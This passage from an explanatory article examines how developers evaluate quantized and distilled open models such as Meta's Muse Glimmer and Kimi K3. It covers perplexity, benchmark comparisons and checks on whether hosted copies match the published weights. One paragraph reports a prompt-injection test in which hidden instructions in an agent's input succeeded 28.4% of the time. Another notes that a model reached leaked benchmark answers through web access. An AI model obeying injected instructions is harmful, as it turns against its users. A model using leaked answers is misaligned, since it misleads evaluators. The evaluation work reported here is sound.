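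Meta's selection procedure makes the benchmark averages more credible. Meta chose the larger build because it predicted held-out text and code best, and the smaller one because it used the least memory. If Meta had instead picked the builds with the highest benchmark scores out of many, luck would probably have inflated those scores.

Meta also deserves credit for reporting answer length, which developers seldom do. The larger build's answers were 3% longer than the original's, and the smaller build's were 3% shorter. *Muse Glimmer 30B* calls the variation not significant but gives no test.

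### What perplexity and recovery figures can show

Meta first compared its candidate builds by the change in negative log-likelihood, which measures how much worse a copy predicts a text. If L is the average of −log(probability) over the actual tokens, then

copy's perplexity / original's perplexity = exp(L_copy − L_original)

An increase of 0.01 in L therefore raises perplexity by about 1%. The measurement takes little compute because the model only reads existing text and doesn't generate answers. *Muse Glimmer 30B* reports that the resulting ranking of builds agreed reasonably well with average accuracy. However, the comparison covered only a few builds, and Nikolić and colleagues found that such measures identify badly damaged copies but rank near-original ones poorly.

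A perplexity figure is even less informative when a developer gives only a relative improvement, which can show that a method helped but not that the copy matches its original. When Google announced its quantization-aware Gemma 3 models in April 2025, it said that the extra training had reduced the rise in perplexity from quantization by 54%. If ordinary rounding had raised perplexity by 0.2, the remaining rise would be about 0.09, and the copy might be hard to tell from the original. If it had raised perplexity by 2.0, about 0.92 would remain, and the copy would probably be noticeably worse.

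Recovery is closer to what users want to know because it is based on tasks with right and wrong answers. But it can hide changed answers and losses in particular areas, as in Red Hat's long-input results. Readers can check for these losses only if the developer publishes the individual scores that make up the average.

### A student compared only with rivals

Meta published far more results for Muse Glimmer as a distilled model, but none of them shows how close it comes to its teacher, Muse Spark. During the first 95% of pre-training, Muse Glimmer learned to match the scores Muse Spark assigned to the 256 most likely tokens at each position. Later training also used token-by-token feedback from Muse Spark on the student's own attempts. The report compares Muse Glimmer with Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B but gives no scores for Muse Spark, so it doesn't directly support the claim that Muse Glimmer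 inherited its teacher's depth and reliability. DeepSeek, by contrast, tested R1 and its distilled students on the same benchmarks.

As with the R1 students, a comparison with rivals helps people choose a model but doesn't show how closely the student matches its teacher. Muse Glimmer scores highest on five of the nine agentic and coding benchmarks, and Qwen3.6-27B on the other four. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Muse Glimmer scores 51.7% and Qwen scores 60.7%. On MCPAtlas, a test of tool use, Muse Glimmer scores 75.5% and Qwen scores 62.5%.

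Small leads over rivals can also mean very little. On AIME 2026, which has 30 questions, Muse Glimmer scored 94.7% and Qwen 94.1%, a gap of less than a fifth of one question. The Muse Glimmer score comes from ten runs by Meta, while the Qwen score is the one Qwen's developer published.

Scores from different sources can differ by much more than that. Moonshot AI notes that GPT-5 scored 65.6% on IMO-AnswerBench, a mathematics test, in the benchmark's own paper, but 76% when Moonshot tested it through OpenAI's service. Moonshot also found that K2 Thinking's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, rose from 44.9% to 51.3% when the model could visit Hugging Face, a website where it might find leaked answers. Moonshot blocked the site and reported the lower score. In both cases, test conditions changed the score by more than many of the quantization losses that developers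 are trying to measure.

Meta compares Muse Glimmer with its teacher, Muse Spark, in one part of its safety assessment. It rates Muse Glimmer's cyber and loss-of-control risks as "moderate or lower" because Muse Spark has that rating and Muse Glimmer is generally weaker. This inference is reasonable for dangerous abilities, since a weaker model can usually do less harm. It would not work for refusals, because a student can be less capable than its teacher but more willing to comply with harmful requests.

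In one of Meta's safety tests, attackers hid malicious instructions in the data that an agent reads. The attacks succeeded against Muse Glimmer 28.4% of the time, compared with 25.6% for Gemma and 40.3% for Qwen. Meta does not state whether it ran its safety tests on the BF16 version or a quantized one, so someone who runs the smaller build at home can't tell whether the 28.4% applies to it.

### Why developers test so little

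Testing reasoning models takes a lot of computation because their answers are so long. If Meta ran each build four times on 15 benchmarks of 400 questions each, every build would produce 24,000 answers, or about 266 million tokens at the BF16 version's average length. The smaller build generates 74.9 tokens per second on an RTX 5090, a powerful consumer graphics card, so testing it would take 41 days, or about 13 with a small draft model to speed up generation. A data centre would finish much sooner by running many questions at once, but the computation would still multiply with every build, language and setting.

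For the largest models, even running the missing original would be expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 5.6 TB in BF16. NVIDIA's copy takes up about 1.6 TB and already needs eight B300 GPUs. Measuring the full effect of quantization-aware training would require training a second version without simulated rounding, which would cost far more than running one.

Developers also argue that no set of tests can be complete. Meta writes that its testing "has not, and could not, cover all scenarios" and asks developers who use its models to run safety tests for their own applications and languages. It warns that quantized versions may show minor differences in unusual cases. NVIDIA also asks users to test its models on data from their own field.

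These arguments justify testing fewer languages or safety scenarios, but they don't explain why Meta leaves out the names and separate scores of the 15 benchmarks it ran, or why NVIDIA leaves out the number of runs. The companies already have that information and could publish it with almost no effort.

### Whether a hosted copy matches the published model

Many people use open models through a hosting company, and a developer's parity claim may not hold for the hosted version. The host can quantize the weights further, compress the cache or use different software. Even the published file can give different results if the software runs it incorrectly.

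Meta's download page describes several such problems. Its sample server command reserves 131,072 tokens and divides them among four simultaneous requests, which leaves 32,768 for each. If a response runs out of room, the server returns no answer and no error, so an evaluator would probably mark the question wrong. Some early files also contained a faulty template that could put two conflicting instructions about reasoning strength into the same prompt. On AIME 2026, Muse Glimmer scored 69.7% at low reasoning strength and 94.7% at high, a far bigger gap than any average loss Meta found from quantization.

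Kimi models have similar requirements. Moonshot AI warns that Kimi K3's output may become highly unstable if the software doesn't return the model's earlier reasoning to it at each turn. NVIDIA's copy of Kimi K3 needs a software patch that comes with the files. Moonshot's chat site gave K2 Thinking fewer tools and steps than the benchmark runs did, and the company said users there might not reproduce the benchmark scores.

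In 2025 Moonshot began to compare the companies that host Kimi K2, in a project called K2 Vendor Verifier. It sends the same requests to its own service and to each host. It then checks whether the host calls a tool in the same cases, and whether the calls follow the required format. The first check uses an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × requests where both call a tool / (Moonshot's tool calls + the host's tool calls)

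Suppose Moonshot's service calls a tool on 500 of 1,000 requests and a host does so on 480, with only 400 requests in common. The host calls a tool on 80 requests where Moonshot's service does not, and does not call one on 100 where Moonshot's does. F1 is therefore 800 / 980, or 0.82. As with flips, comparing only the totals would miss most of this disagreement, because they differ by just 20 requests.

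A host's F1 can fall below 1 even if the host has not damaged the model, because Moonshot's own service may handle the same request differently the second time. The fair comparison is therefore with a repeat run of that service. A correctly formatted call can also be useless, for example if it searches for the wrong customer. A poor result could come from quantization, a faulty template or a bug in the code that reads the tool calls, and the score does not show which.

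Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a more general check in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They collect several answers to each prompt from a hosted model and from the published weights, then test whether the two sets could come from the same distribution. Their measure compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, counting the positions at which the text matches:

difference = matches within the host's answers + matches within the reference answers − 2 × matches between the two

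Each term is an average over pairs of answers. Suppose the published model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, while the host gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the published model match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two from the host match with probability 0.50, and an answer from one matches an answer from the other with probability 0.50. The difference is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. It would be zero if both answered "yes" 70% of the time. Random sampling also produces small differences between identical models, so the researchers check whether the measured value is larger than chance would explain.

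With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of model changes, so it detected a typical change about three times in four. The researchers applied it to commercial services that hosted four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Of 31 combinations of model and host, 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. If every host had served the published model, a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced only one or two such results.

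The other 20 may include altered models that the test missed. A detected difference also doesn't mean that the answers are worse, because adding a hidden watermark to the text also changes the distribution. To learn whether the hosted model is less accurate, a user would still need to run both versions on questions with known answers.
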